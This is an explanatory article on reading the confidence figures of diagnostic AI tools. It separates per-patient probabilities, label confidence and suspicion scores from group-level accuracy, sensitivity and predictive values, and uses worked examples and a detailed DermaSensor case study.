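# Telling a Diagnostic AI Tool's Confidence in One Prediction from Its Overall Accuracy

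## What a probability for one patient and an accuracy figure each measure

A diagnostic AI tool is a computer program that uses information about a patient, such as a chest X-ray, a blood result or questionnaire answers, to estimate whether the patient has a particular disease. Developers build one by fitting a statistical model or a neural network to the records of past patients whose diagnoses are known. These tools are a type of clinical decision-support system, software that gives clinicians information to consider but leaves the decision to them.

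Diagnostic AI tools come with two kinds of percentage. One appears on the screen beside a result, as in "pneumonia, 80%", and applies to the patient whose X-ray the clinician is viewing. The other appears in a brochure or journal article, as in "90% accurate" or "96% sensitivity", and comes from running the tool on a group of people with established diagnoses and counting how often it was right. Both seem to show how far to trust the tool, but they can differ widely for the same patient.

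Gray, Page and colleagues reviewed 130 tools that clinicians use or that their developers have put online, in *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*. Of these, 71 display a probability for the patient. Developers tested 96 of the 130 using the AUC, a measure of how well a tool ranks patients, and 66 using counts of right and wrong classifications. A clinician who reads a probability and then looks up the evidence behind it will therefore usually find a different kind of figure.

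### One thousand patients

An invented example shows how the numbers differ. A hospital tries a tool on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a disease according to a definitive test, called the reference standard. The tool flags 180 patients as having the disease and does not flag the other 820.

| | Have the disease | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 810 | 820 |
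| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Prevalence* is the share of the tested group that has the disease, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. *Accuracy* is the share of all predictions that were correct. The tool flagged 90 of the ill patients and did not flag 810 of the healthy ones, so 900 of its 1,000 predictions were correct, an accuracy of 90%.

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags, here 90 of 100. *Specificity* is the share of people without the disease whom the tool does not flag, here 810 of 900. Both are 90%, the same as the tool's accuracy, so a manufacturer could truthfully report "90%" for all three measures.

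For a flagged patient, a doctor needs the *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the disease. Here it is 90 of 180, or 50%. The other 50% are false alarms, and this share is the *false discovery rate* (FDR). For an unflagged patient, she needs the *negative predictive value* (NPV), the share of unflagged people who do not have the disease. Here it is 810 of 820, or 98.8%. The tool missed the disease in the other ten, so the *false omission rate* (FOR) is 1.2%.

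This tool is right about a flagged patient half the time, even though every figure in its brochure is 90%. It wrongly flags a tenth of healthy people and correctly flags nine tenths of ill people, and because healthy people outnumber ill people nine to one in this group, those two numbers are equal. PPV and NPV change with prevalence, according to Bayes' rule, so the 50% applies to a group in which one patient in ten is ill.

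Sensitivity and PPV have the same numerator, the 90 true positives, and differ only in the denominator. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, describe the difference in terms of time. Sensitivity works backward from the diagnosis, which nobody knows when the tool runs, to what the tool predicted, while PPV works forward from the prediction, which the clinician has, to the diagnosis. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, traces the habit of swapping them to an old logical error called the confusion of the inverse. For example, a dog very probably has four legs, but an animal with four legs is not very probably a dog. One of the published tests he tabulates, from shoulder-pain research, has a sensitivity of 96% and a PPV of 15%.

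In *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021) give results for PSA density, the blood level of a prostate protein divided by the volume of the prostate, in 2,162 men who had biopsies. At the chosen cut-off, the test flagged 489 of the 499 men with clinically significant cancer, a sensitivity of 98%, but it also flagged 1,400 men without it. Only 26% of the men with a positive result had clinically significant cancer, and the test classified roughly 35% of all the men correctly.

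High accuracy doesn't show that a program is useful. A program that flagged nobody would also score 90% on the 1,000 patients in the example, since it would be right about the 900 healthy ones and wrong about the 100 who are ill. Its accuracy would be even higher for a rarer disease. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians and researchers, warns that a program screening for a rare condition can have high accuracy and no clinical value.

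### The same patients, sorted by what the screen shows

A flag is a coarse summary. If the tool also displays each patient's probability of disease, we can sort the 1,000 patients by it.

| Displayed probability of disease | Patients | Have the disease | Tool's prediction | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60 | 48 | Disease | 48 |
| 50% | 60 | 30 | Disease | 30 |
| 20% | 60 | 12 | Disease | 12 |
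| About 1.2% | 820 | 10 | No disease | 810 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | | 900 |

Of the 60 patients for whom the tool shows 80% in this example, 48 (80%) have the disease, and the displayed probabilities in the other rows also match the observed frequencies. This agreement is called *calibration*. The example was built to have it, but with a real tool somebody has to check it by comparing the displayed probabilities with how often patients turn out to have the disease.

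A well-calibrated 80% means that 80% of the patients who get that number have the disease, though any one of them either has it or does not. *Beyond calibration* (2022) calls it a common mistake to read a calibrated score as each patient's own true probability. For example, 60 patients who get a score of 50% might include 30 whose symptoms and history would put their chance at 90% and 30 whose chance is 10%. If 27 patients in the first group and 3 in the second are ill, that is 30 of 60, so the score is perfectly calibrated. A clinician who knows something about the patient that the tool does not can therefore have good reason to depart from a calibrated number.

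Both percentages are shares of a group. The 80% describes the 60 patients whom the tool scored alike, and the 90% describes all 1,000 patients, most of whom are very different from the flagged patient.

### The threshold, and what ranking leaves out

The example tool flags anyone whose displayed probability is 10% or more. This cut-off is called the *decision threshold*. A threshold this low flags people who are probably well, and the usual reason for choosing it is that missing a disease does more harm than raising a false alarm. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues apply this reasoning to ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. The commonly recommended threshold for ADNEX is also 10%, above which the patient gets the more extensive operation. Choosing 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one that a woman with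 cancer needed. Among 894 women, the model flagged 578, of whom 414 had cancer, and missed 20 cancers among the other 316. Its sensitivity was 95% and its accuracy was 79%.

In *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, clinicians describe working with a tool whose makers had set a low threshold to favour sensitivity. They felt that it flagged too many X-rays as abnormal, and preferred to wait for the radiologist before acting on an "abnormal" result.

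If the threshold in the example goes up from 10% to 50%, the tool flags 120 patients instead of 180. It now catches 78 of the 100 cases. Its accuracy rises to 93.6% because it avoids 48 false alarms among the patients shown 20%. Each patient's displayed probability stays the same. An accuracy figure depends on the tool, the threshold and the group tested, so it is of little use to a buyer who doesn't know the threshold and the group.

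The AUC does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. In the example there are 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. Counting each tie as half, the patient with the disease scores higher in 83,160 of them, so the AUC is 0.92. An AUC of 0.5 would mean that the tool ranks patients no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 would mean that every patient with the disease scores higher than every patient without it.

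But the AUC measures only how well the tool ranks patients. If a fault made the tool display a tenth of each probability (8%, 5%, 2% and 0.12%) and the hospital also lowered the threshold to 1%, the tool would flag the same 180 patients. Accuracy, sensitivity, specificity, PPV, NPV and AUC would all stay the same, but a doctor would see "8%" beside patients of whom four in five are ill. These six measures therefore can't show whether the displayed probabilities are correct.

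*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British calculators of ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, which other researchers had tested on two million patients. Their AUCs were almost the same, 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated and NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206. A health service choosing by AUC alone would have picked NICE Framingham, despite its poorer calibration.

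### Accuracy as an average of individual chances

The two kinds of number do have an exact connection, and it explains why people run them together. Give every prediction its own chance of being correct. For a flagged patient the prediction is "disease", so the chance is the probability of disease: 80%, 50% or 20%. For an unflagged patient the prediction is "no disease", and the chance is 98.8%. Now take the average over all 1,000 predictions:

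(60 × 0.80 + 60 × 0.50 + 60 × 0.20 + 820 × 0.988) ÷ 1,000 = (48 + 30 + 12 + 810) ÷ 1,000 = 0.90

Accuracy is the average, over everyone in the tested group, of each prediction's chance of being correct. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes how to estimate a tool's accuracy at a new hospital, before anyone has confirmed the diagnoses, by averaging the tool's confidence over the new patients. This method depends on the confidence being calibrated. Modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, so their average raw confidence is usually higher than their real accuracy.

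*Estimating Multi-label Accuracy using Labelset Distributions* (2022) defines a classifier's confidence in a single prediction as the "expected accuracy" of that prediction, so 60% confidence is an expected accuracy of 0.6. The definition is correct, but it uses the word "accuracy" for a number about one patient, which makes that number easier to confuse with the tool's overall accuracy.

None of the four groups has a 90% chance of a correct prediction. The average is 90% because the tool is right about 99% of the time on the 820 easy cases and half the time on the 180 hard ones.

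Whether 90% is a fair estimate for one patient depends on what the clinician knows. If she knows only that the tool has made a prediction about someone from this group, the chance that the prediction is correct is 90%. Once she learns that the tool flagged the patient, the chance drops to 50%, and once she reads 20% on the screen, it is 20%. She should therefore stop using the accuracy figure for this patient as soon as she sees the result.

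A tool's stated confidence can also be right on average but wrong for every group of predictions. Suppose that the tool printed "90% confident" beside each of its 1,000 predictions. It would be correct 90% of the time overall, as stated, but its flags would be right half the time and its all-clears nearly always. Li and colleagues find this problem more generally where one class is much rarer than another, as disease usually is. Existing corrections adjust the confidence for every class in the same way, which can make overall confidence match overall accuracy while widening the gap between the classes. They instead correct each class separately.

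### Probability of disease and confidence in the label

The example tool shows 20% for 60 patients, of whom 12 have the disease and 48 do not. The probability of disease for one of these patients is 20%.

Another tool might look at the same patient, pick the likelier answer and print that with a number beside it: "No disease, 80%". This number is the *confidence in the label*, the tool's estimate that the diagnosis it chose is correct. *Application of machine learning with MALDI-TOF MS for rapid differentiation*, which tests classifiers for antibiotic-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus*, gives a formula for the conversion when the cut-off is 0.5:

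confidence = |output − 0.5| + 0.5

Outputs of 0.2 and 0.8 are both 0.3 away from the midpoint of 0.5, so both give a confidence of 0.8. The tool can therefore show "80%" for two patients even though 48 of 60 people like one of them are ill and 48 of 60 people like the other are well. Only the label distinguishes the two results, so a clinician who copies the number into the notes without the label has not recorded whether the tool predicted that the patient was ill or well.

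The formula works only when the threshold is 50%. The example tool's threshold is 10%, so it flags the patient, whose probability of disease is 20%. The formula still returns 80%, which is the chance that "no disease" is correct, but the tool did not give that label. The chance that the flag is correct is 20%. An average of individual chances estimates the tool's accuracy only if each chance is for the label the tool gave. Averaging the formula's numbers over the 1,000 patients would give 93.6%, which is the accuracy the tool would have at a threshold of 50%.

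Teaching material sometimes treats a tool's confidence and the probability of disease as the same thing. An interactive page from Stanford Medicine lets learners move a threshold along a scale marked "AI Confidence Score (probability of pneumonia)". A score of 5% on that scale means the tool gives a 95% probability that the patient does not have pneumonia, yet the label makes it look like low confidence. Some practising doctors are also puzzled by confidence figures. In interviews for *CheXplain* (2020), which describes the design of a chest X-ray system, one question from physicians was why the AI was "only 90% sure" and not 100%.

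### The error in its two directions

The *group-to-patient error* is reading the tool's accuracy as one patient's chance of having the disease. For example, a doctor remembers from training that the tool is "90% accurate." When it flags a woman in his clinic, he tells her she almost certainly has the disease and starts a drug with serious side effects without ordering the confirmatory test. Based on the flag alone, her chance was 50%. If the screen showed 20%, four out of five women with that reading who were treated this way did not have the disease.

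Gray and colleagues describe this reasoning as a risk of publishing high accuracy figures, and compare it to the base-rate fallacy in ordinary medical testing. Valetopoulou, Williams and Marcus (2024), in *Can artificial intelligence improve medicine’s uncomfortable relationship with Maths?*, recall a question about that fallacy that Casscells and colleagues put to clinicians in 1978. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and the test for it has a false positive rate of 5%. The clinicians were asked how likely someone with a positive result is to have the disease. The answer is about 2%, because about 50 healthy people in every 1,000 test positive along with the one who is ill. Most of the clinicians overestimated it, and a replication 36 years later had similar results. Neither study involved an AI tool, but interpreting a flag from one requires the same inference.

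Health Education England, which trained National Health Service staff, advised clinicians in *5.1 Aspects of clinical reasoning and decision making (CRDM)* that high confidence in a technology can be justified even when the appropriate confidence in one of its predictions is low, and that they should judge each case separately.

The *patient-to-group error* is the reverse mistake of treating this patient's 80% as the tool's accuracy. A doctor sees "80%" beside one patient and concludes that the tool gets one case in five wrong. The tool doesn't flag her next patient, but she believes he still has a one-in-five chance of the disease and sends him for a biopsy. His chance was 1.2%, and a clinic that biopsied patients like him would do 82 biopsies for each case it found.

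There is less evidence that people make the inference in this direction, from a tool's confidence in one prediction to its overall accuracy. *Beyond Predictions* (2025), a study of how people work with AI advice, cites an earlier finding that a model's displayed confidence strongly affects how accurate users believe the model to be and how willing they are to follow it. This shows that people make the inference, but not in a clinic, and it doesn't show how often the inference leads to a bad decision. The inference has some basis, since a clinician who saw the confidence for all 1,000 predictions and knew they were calibrated could average them to get the tool's accuracy, but she has seen only one.

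Designers can lead users to mistake a tool's confidence in one prediction for its overall accuracy. Sheng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare*, reviewed 43 papers on clinical interfaces and listed what the screens display. They distinguish "AI confidence", which is specific to a patient, from "model performance", which designers calculate for a cohort. But they illustrate a reason to display confidence with a system whose users wanted to know "how well the system can do", which is a question about performance.

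## Finding out which number the tool is showing

A number beside a diagnosis may be a calibrated probability of disease, the tool's confidence in the label it chose, or a suspicion score that ranks patients without giving any of them a chance. It may be shorthand for a category such as "high risk". It may also be a performance claim, a result from a study of other people that the manufacturer has printed on the screen, the box or the website. (A chatbot's stated confidence has problems of its own, which a later section covers.)

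The word next to the number is a poor guide, because manufacturers use "risk", "probability", "likelihood" and "confidence" loosely. A percent sign doesn't help much either. In *Making Sense of AI Risk Scores*, Cen, Siderius and colleagues point out that a forecast of a 20% chance of rain could mean that it would rain on 20 of 100 days with the same weather conditions, that it will rain for a fifth of the day, or that two of ten meteorologists expect rain. They add that even the designers of AI tools are often unsure what their risk scores mean.

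### Five checks

For these checks, a reader needs a few past results from the tool and its instructions for use, the document a manufacturer supplies with a medical device.

1. See whether the number changes from patient to patient. Compare the results of someone who was plainly ill and someone who was plainly well. A figure that is the same for both, such as "sensitivity 96%" at the foot of the screen, is a performance claim.
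2. Look up the output in the instructions. Words such as "similarity", "suspicion" or "abnormality" point to a suspicion score, and so does a scale that stops at 10. A scale from 0 to 100 settles nothing, since a suspicion score can have that range too, and mammography tools differ in the scales they use.
3. If the number is a percentage, look at what the well patient got. "2%" means that the number is about the disease. "98%" beside the word "normal" means that it is confidence in the label. If a tool chooses the likelier of two answers and its percentages never fall below 50%, it is almost certainly showing confidence in the label.
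4. Look for evidence of calibration: a table or graph that sets the displayed percentages against how often patients turned out to have the disease, in patients whose records the developers did not use to build the tool. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC don't count. Without such evidence, treat the number as a suspicion score, whatever the screen calls it.
5. If the tool shows a category, find the share of people in that category who had the disease, and the study that the share comes from. "High risk" could mean 60% or 6%.

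When the instructions don't answer these questions, the only option is to ask the manufacturer. Cen and colleagues want every AI decision tool to come with a specification that states what its outputs mean, how the system produces them and what data its developers trained it on. They also want users to be told about every update, which matters for the fourth check because a calibration study of last year's version may not apply to this year's.

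Some scores can't be converted to a probability. *Exploring Laser-Induced Plasma Spectroscopy for Skin Cancer Patients* describes a score for skin lesions that reflects their relative content of substances such as calcium and magnesium. The score has no fixed range that defines cancer, and a higher number is only a reason to examine the lesion more closely.

### Why a neural network's output looks like a percentage

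Many diagnostic tools are neural networks, and a neural network does not start with a percentage. Its last layer produces one raw score, called a *logit*, for each diagnosis on its list. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The *softmax* function then converts the logits into numbers between 0 and 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes every result positive, and divides each result by the total:

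output for diagnosis A = e^(logit A) ÷ (e^(logit A) + e^(logit B) + …)

Suppose a network reads a chest X-ray and produces a logit of 3 for "pneumonia" and 1 for "no pneumonia". Then e³ is about 20.1 and e¹ is about 2.7, so the output for pneumonia is 20.1 ÷ (20.1 + 2.7), or about 0.88. The screen shows "pneumonia, 88%".

The calculation doesn't use how many patients with such X-rays had pneumonia. Any two logits would give two numbers that add up to 100%. If a second network produced logits twice as large for every patient, here 6 and 2, it would choose the same labels and rank the patients in the same order, so its accuracy and AUC would be identical. But it would show 98% for this X-ray, so at most one of the two networks can be calibrated.

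The usual training method gives a reason to call these outputs probabilities. Developers usually train a network with a penalty, the *cross-entropy loss*, that grows as the output for the correct diagnosis shrinks. If the network cannot tell the patients in a large group apart, and 70% of them are ill, the average penalty for that group is lowest when the network outputs 70%. A network that had learned perfectly would therefore be calibrated. But a large network can almost memorize its training patients. Once it classifies nearly all of them correctly, it can still reduce the penalty by making its logits larger, which pushes the outputs towards 0% and 100%. It then gives new patients similarly extreme outputs, although it is wrong about them more often.

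Softmax also divides the full 100% among the diagnoses on the list. A network whose only options are "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" will split 100% between them even for an X-ray of a broken rib or a photograph of a cat. Tools that look for several findings at once often use a related function, the *sigmoid*, which scores each finding separately, so a patient can get 70% for pneumonia and 60% for fluid around the lung. A reader can often tell the two designs apart by adding up the percentages. Both kinds of output need a calibration check.

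Cen and colleagues write that the outputs of many popular networks pass for probabilities only because they fall between 0 and 1, with little evidence that they are probabilities in any verifiable sense. In *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics*, Pacholec, Flatland and colleagues (2025) describe an imaginary tool that examines images of dogs' cells for lymphoma and outputs 0.8. Unless somebody has calibrated the tool against clinical outcomes, a vet has no way to interpret the 0.8 and would be wrong to read it as an 80% chance of lymphoma. Pacholec and colleagues would like tools to show both the raw output and a calibrated confidence in the label.

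### DermaSensor's score from 1 to 10

DermaSensor, a handheld device for checking skin lesions, is a good test of these checks because its manufacturer and its regulator have published nearly all the numbers. A doctor touches the tip to a mole or other lesion. The device shines white light into the skin, measures the light that scatters back, and compares the pattern with those of known cancers and harmless lesions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized it in January 2024 to help doctors who are not dermatologists decide whether to refer a patient. They may use it only on lesions they already suspect, in patients aged 40 and above. The company announced a German launch in September 2026 (*DermaSensor startet in Deutschland über die DERMALYTICA-Sparte von ContraCare*, 2026).

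DermaSensor's screen shows either "Monitor" or "Investigate Further", and the second result comes with a score from 1 to 10. According to the *Device Label*, the score indicates how similar the lesion's light pattern is to those of malignant lesions in studies, with 10 the most similar. The screen doesn't show a probability, and the label doesn't describe the score as one.

To find out what a result implies for a patient, we need the counts from the main study behind the authorization, DERM-SUCCESS. They are in the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics (2024) reproduces. Primary care doctors at 22 sites in the United States and Australia scanned 1,579 lesions that they suspected of being cancer, and every lesion then went for biopsy. The biopsies found 224 malignant lesions, a total that includes 19 highly atypical moles. The device flagged 214 of the 224, a sensitivity of 95.5%, and cleared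 281 of the 1,355 benign lesions, a specificity of 20.7%. Subtraction gives the rest:

| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Investigate Further" | 214 | 1,074 | 1,288 |
| "Monitor" | 10 | 281 | 291 |
| Total | 224 | 1,355 | 1,579 |

The PPV is 214 of 1,288, or 16.6%, so about five in six flags were false alarms. The NPV is 281 of 291, or 96.6%. *Primary Care Physician Use of Elastic Scattering Spectroscopy on Skin Lesions* (Merry, Croghan and colleagues, 2025), the published report of the study, gives the same PPV and NPV. The accuracy is 495 correct results (214 + 281) out of 1,579, or 31%.

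The device's accuracy was only 31%, but a device that printed "Monitor" every time would have scored 86% while missing all 224 cancers. The doctors in the study, judging without the device, had a sensitivity of 83.0% and a specificity of 54.2%, for an accuracy of about 58%. They missed about 38 cancers, while the device missed 10. The FDA accepted the device's low specificity because missing a cancer, especially melanoma, does much more harm than an unnecessary referral, and because doctors are supposed to weigh the result with everything else they know about the lesion.

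### What a score of 10 means

The FDA summary also gives the number of malignant lesions at each score. Added up in the groups that the company uses, they come to this:

| Result | Lesions | Malignant | Share malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Monitor" | 291 | 10 | 3.4% |
| Score 1–3 | 592 | 35 | 5.9% |
| Score 4–7 | 456 | 84 | 18.4% |
| Score 8–10 | 240 | 95 | 39.6% |

A summary sheet from DermaSensor has the same 5.9%, 18.4% and 39.6%, so these figures come from DERM-SUCCESS and cover all three common skin cancers (melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma). DermaSensor's *Clinical Compendium 2025* rounds them to 6%, 18% and 40%. It also lists scores of 1–3 as 29% of all results and scores of 4–7 as 37%, but according to the FDA's counts, those two percentages are swapped.

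Multiplying the score by ten does not give the probability that a lesion is malignant. Of the 62 lesions that scored 10, 38 (61%) were malignant, and with so few lesions the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 73%. The share was 28% at a score of 7 and about 12% at a score of 5. It doesn't rise at every step either. It was slightly lower at a score of 8 (26%) than at 7, and lower at 2 (3.3%) than at 1 (6.4%), though differences that small may be due to chance.

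Lesions that scored 1 to 5 were less likely to be malignant than the average enrolled lesion, even though the device labelled them "Investigate Further". These scores made up 827 of the 1,288 flags, or nearly two thirds. Only 61 of those lesions (7.4%) were malignant, compared with 14.2% of all the lesions that the doctors enrolled. Of the lesions that scored 2, 3.3% were malignant, practically the same as for "Monitor".

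According to the label, doctors should not ignore a score of 1, 2 or 3, even though doing so might seem reasonable. If they treated those scores as negative, the device would catch 179 of the 224 cancers, a sensitivity of 80%, which is lower than the doctors achieved unaided. The advertised sensitivity is for the category shown on the screen, and it holds only if doctors act on every flag, including those with a score of 1.

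A single score is also limited evidence because it often changes when a doctor scans the same lesion again. In a repeatability study of 64 lesions, the second scan gave the same score less than 37.5% of the time for scores of 1 to 8, and 62.5% of the time for a 10. Negative results agreed between scans 46% of the time. The share of malignant lesions at each score also changes with prevalence, so the FDA does not offer the study's shares as predictions for other clinics.

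There is some evidence on how well the share of malignant lesions at a given score carries over to other patients. Jaklitsch, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective evaluation of an AI-enabled elastic scattering spectroscopy device for triage*, tested the device on 150 lesions that patients themselves had worried about and brought to dermatology clinics. Cancer was about as common as in DERM-SUCCESS, at 14.7%. The overall PPV was 15.9%, and 31% of the lesions that scored 7 to 10 were malignant, close to the 36% for the same scores in DERM-SUCCESS. But there were only 22 cancers, and dermatologists biopsied fewer than half of the lesions. For the rest, the "true" answer was one dermatologist's opinion.

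### The melanoma figures come from another study

The company also publishes a second set of percentages for the same score groups: 10% for 1–3, 21% for 4–7 and 47% for 8–10. *Multicenter prospective blinded melanoma detection study with a handheld elastic scattering spectroscopy* (Hartman, Trepanowski and colleagues, 2023) describes the study they come from, DERM-ASSESS III. This set measures something different from the first, in different patients. It gives the share of lesions in each score group that were melanoma, among 440 that dermatologists scanned and suspected of being melanoma specifically. Most of these dermatologists worked in practices that see a lot of melanoma.

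The 47% is based on 19 lesions, 9 of them melanomas, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 25% to 70%. All three percentages also leave out some of the lesions that the device flagged. The main analysis compared 44 melanomas with 326 benign lesions and excluded 44 severely abnormal moles and 26 other cancers. The device flagged 42 melanomas and 220 benign lesions, which gives the published PPV of 42 ÷ 262, or 16.0%. It also flagged 38 of the severely abnormal moles. A doctor who sees "Investigate Further" can't know in advance whether her patient's lesion is one of these moles. Including them lowers the chance of melanoma to 42 ÷ 300, or 14%, and including the other cancers lowers it slightly more.

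The two studies are easy to mix up because both have a sensitivity of 95.5%. In DERM-SUCCESS, the device detected 214 of 224 cancers of all three kinds, and in DERM-ASSESS III it detected 42 of 44 melanomas. DERM-SUCCESS took place in primary care, where doctors are meant to use the device, and the device's sensitivity there for melanoma and severely atypical moles was 87.5% (42 of 48). *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Melanoma Diagnosis*, a review, mixes up the two studies by calling DERM-ASSESS III the pivotal trial and giving its specificity as "20.7–32.5%", a range that combines one result from each study.

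### Where "96%" comes from, and what "accuracy" means in the advertising

A doctor is most likely to remember the figure 96%. DermaSensor's *A Skin Cancer Detection Device* correctly gives it as the device's sensitivity for the three cancers. It may be the 95.5% rounded up, or the 96.3% that Merry and colleagues report for patients aged 40 and over. Another company page, *Skin Cancer Detection Right from Your Exam Room*, presents the same number as "96% accuracy", although the accuracy in the pivotal study, by the ordinary definition, was 31%.

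The first of these pages also calls an AUC of 0.76 "overall device accuracy". That AUC, from DERM-ASSESS III, measures only how well the device ranked the lesions. In that study, the device classified 148 of 370 lesions correctly, or 40%. Researchers do sometimes use "accuracy" as a general word for how well a test performs, but a buyer who reads "accuracy 0.76" will think that the device is right about three lesions in four. MedPath's news article *FDA approves DermaSensor first AI powered skin cancer detection device* reports 97% accuracy in identifying benign lesions, but the device identified 21% of them. The 97% is evidently the NPV.

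None of these numbers is the chance that a flagged patient has cancer. In DERM-SUCCESS, that chance was 17% given only the flag and at most 61% given the score as well. The chance closest to 96% for any patient was the 96.6% chance that a lesion with a "Monitor" result was *benign*.

Other skin tools show the same pattern, partly because their makers can choose the sensitivity. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes PROVE-AI, a study in which researchers set an algorithm's threshold in advance to reach 95% sensitivity. On 603 lesions, 95 of them melanomas, its sensitivity was 96.8%, which an advertisement could also present as "97%", and its specificity was 37.4%. From those figures, about 410 lesions got a positive result, and 92 of those (22%) were melanomas.

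### What each number lets a reader say

| Number on the screen or in the brochure | What a reader can say | Usual misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated probability of disease: "pneumonia, 80%" | Of 100 patients like those in the calibration study who get this number, about 80 have the disease | "The tool is right 80% of the time" |
| Confidence in the label: "no disease, 80%" | If it is calibrated, about 80 of 100 such labels are correct | "There is an 80% chance of disease" |
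| Raw softmax or sigmoid output: "0.88" | The tool finds this patient more suspicious than one with 0.60 for the same disease | "There is an 88% chance of disease" |
| Suspicion score: "7 out of 10" | This lesion looks more like known cancers than one that scores 3 | "There is a 70% chance of cancer" |
| Category: "Investigate Further" | The result crossed the tool's threshold; in the main study, 17% of such lesions were malignant | "The patient probably has cancer" |
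| Performance claim: "96% sensitivity" | In the study, the tool flagged about 96 of every 100 cancers | "A flagged patient has a 96% chance of cancer" |

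## Working out the chance for one patient from sensitivity and specificity

Some tools show only a flag. A reader can look up the tool's sensitivity and specificity, but to work out the chance that a flagged patient is ill, she also needs the chance, estimated before the tool ran, that the patient has the disease. Doctors call this the *pretest probability*. If she knows only which clinic the patient came to, it is the prevalence of the disease in that clinic.

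### Three forms of one calculation

Take a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in a clinic where 1% of patients have the disease. The easiest method uses *natural frequencies*, which are probabilities stated as counts of people. Imagine 1,000 patients from the clinic and sort them:

1. Ten have the disease, and the tool flags 9 of them.
2. The other 990 do not have it, and the tool wrongly flags 99 of them.
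3. The tool therefore flags 108 patients, and 9 of the 108 are ill. That is 8.3%.

*Bayes' rule* does the same thing with proportions:

PPV = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ [(prevalence × sensitivity) + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]

PPV = (0.01 × 0.90) ÷ [(0.01 × 0.90) + (0.99 × 0.10)] = 0.009 ÷ 0.108 = 0.083

The calculation divides the share of all patients who are ill and get a flag by the share who get a flag, whether or not they are ill.

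The third form uses odds, which are the chance of having the disease divided by the chance of not having it. A chance of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The *positive likelihood ratio* is how many times more likely the tool is to flag a person with the disease than a person without it:

positive likelihood ratio = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity) = 0.90 ÷ 0.10 = 9

Multiplying the starting odds by 9 gives 9 to 99, and 9 ÷ (9 + 99) is again 8.3%. For a patient the tool doesn't flag, the multiplier is the *negative likelihood ratio*, (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity, which here is 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.11.

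The same tool gives very different results as prevalence changes:

| Prevalence | Ill patients flagged, per 1,000 | Well patients flagged, per 1,000 | Chance of disease after a flag (PPV) | Chance of disease without a flag (FOR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8.3% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% | 1.2% |
| 40% | 360 | 60 | 85.7% | 6.9% |

A likelihood ratio measures how much a result should change a doctor's estimate of the chance of disease, whatever the prevalence, which makes it useful for comparing tools. DermaSensor's main study found 95.5% sensitivity and 20.7% specificity, which gives a positive likelihood ratio of only 1.2. A flag therefore raised the chance of cancer from 14.2% to 16.6%. A flag from a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would have raised it to about 60%, even though that tool's sensitivity is lower. DermaSensor's "Monitor" result is more informative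 than its flag, with a negative likelihood ratio of 0.22.

These methods apply when the tool gives only a flag, without a probability. A displayed probability already has a starting probability built into it, and adjusting the displayed figure for a new population takes a different calculation, which a later section covers.

### Choosing the starting probability

AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, recommends building the starting probability in steps. The clinician begins with how common the disease is in the population the patient comes from. She adjusts that figure for the patient's history and then for the physical examination, since each symptom or sign has its own sensitivity and specificity, and applies the test result last. Local disease rates were easy to look up for COVID-19 but are not for most diseases. The main source of figures on symptoms and signs is The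 Rational Clinical Examination, a series in the journal JAMA.

*Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) describes a 43-year-old woman with atypical chest pain, a normal heart tracing and no risk factors. A panel of doctors used the medical literature to put her chance of cardiac ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, at between 1% and 4.4%. The positive likelihood ratio of an exercise stress test is between 2.0 and 2.7. If her test is positive, her chance rises to between 2% and 11%, so she probably still doesn't have the condition.

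When a patient's starting chance of disease is uncertain, it is sensible to carry a range through the calculation. If a doctor thinks the chance is between 5% and 20%, and a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags the patient, the chance is now between 32% and 69%. If she would order the same next test at both ends of that range, she doesn't need a better estimate.

Two mistakes are easy to make in this calculation. One is to use the prevalence from the developer's study, which may have included a much higher share of ill patients than the clinic sees. The other is to count the same evidence twice. The DermaSensor study enrolled only lesions that doctors already suspected, so its 14.2% prevalence reflects that suspicion. A doctor who raises this figure because a lesion "looks suspicious" counts the suspicion twice. The same happens if a tool takes the patient's age and symptoms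 as inputs and the doctor has already used them to set the starting chance.

### When published sensitivity and specificity do not carry over

The calculation assumes that the tool will catch the same share of ill patients in the clinic as it did in the study. Prevalence alone does not change sensitivity or specificity, but both depend on which ill and well people the researchers tested. Advanced tumours are easier to detect than early ones, and it is easier to rule out the disease in a healthy volunteer than in a patient with a similar-looking disease.

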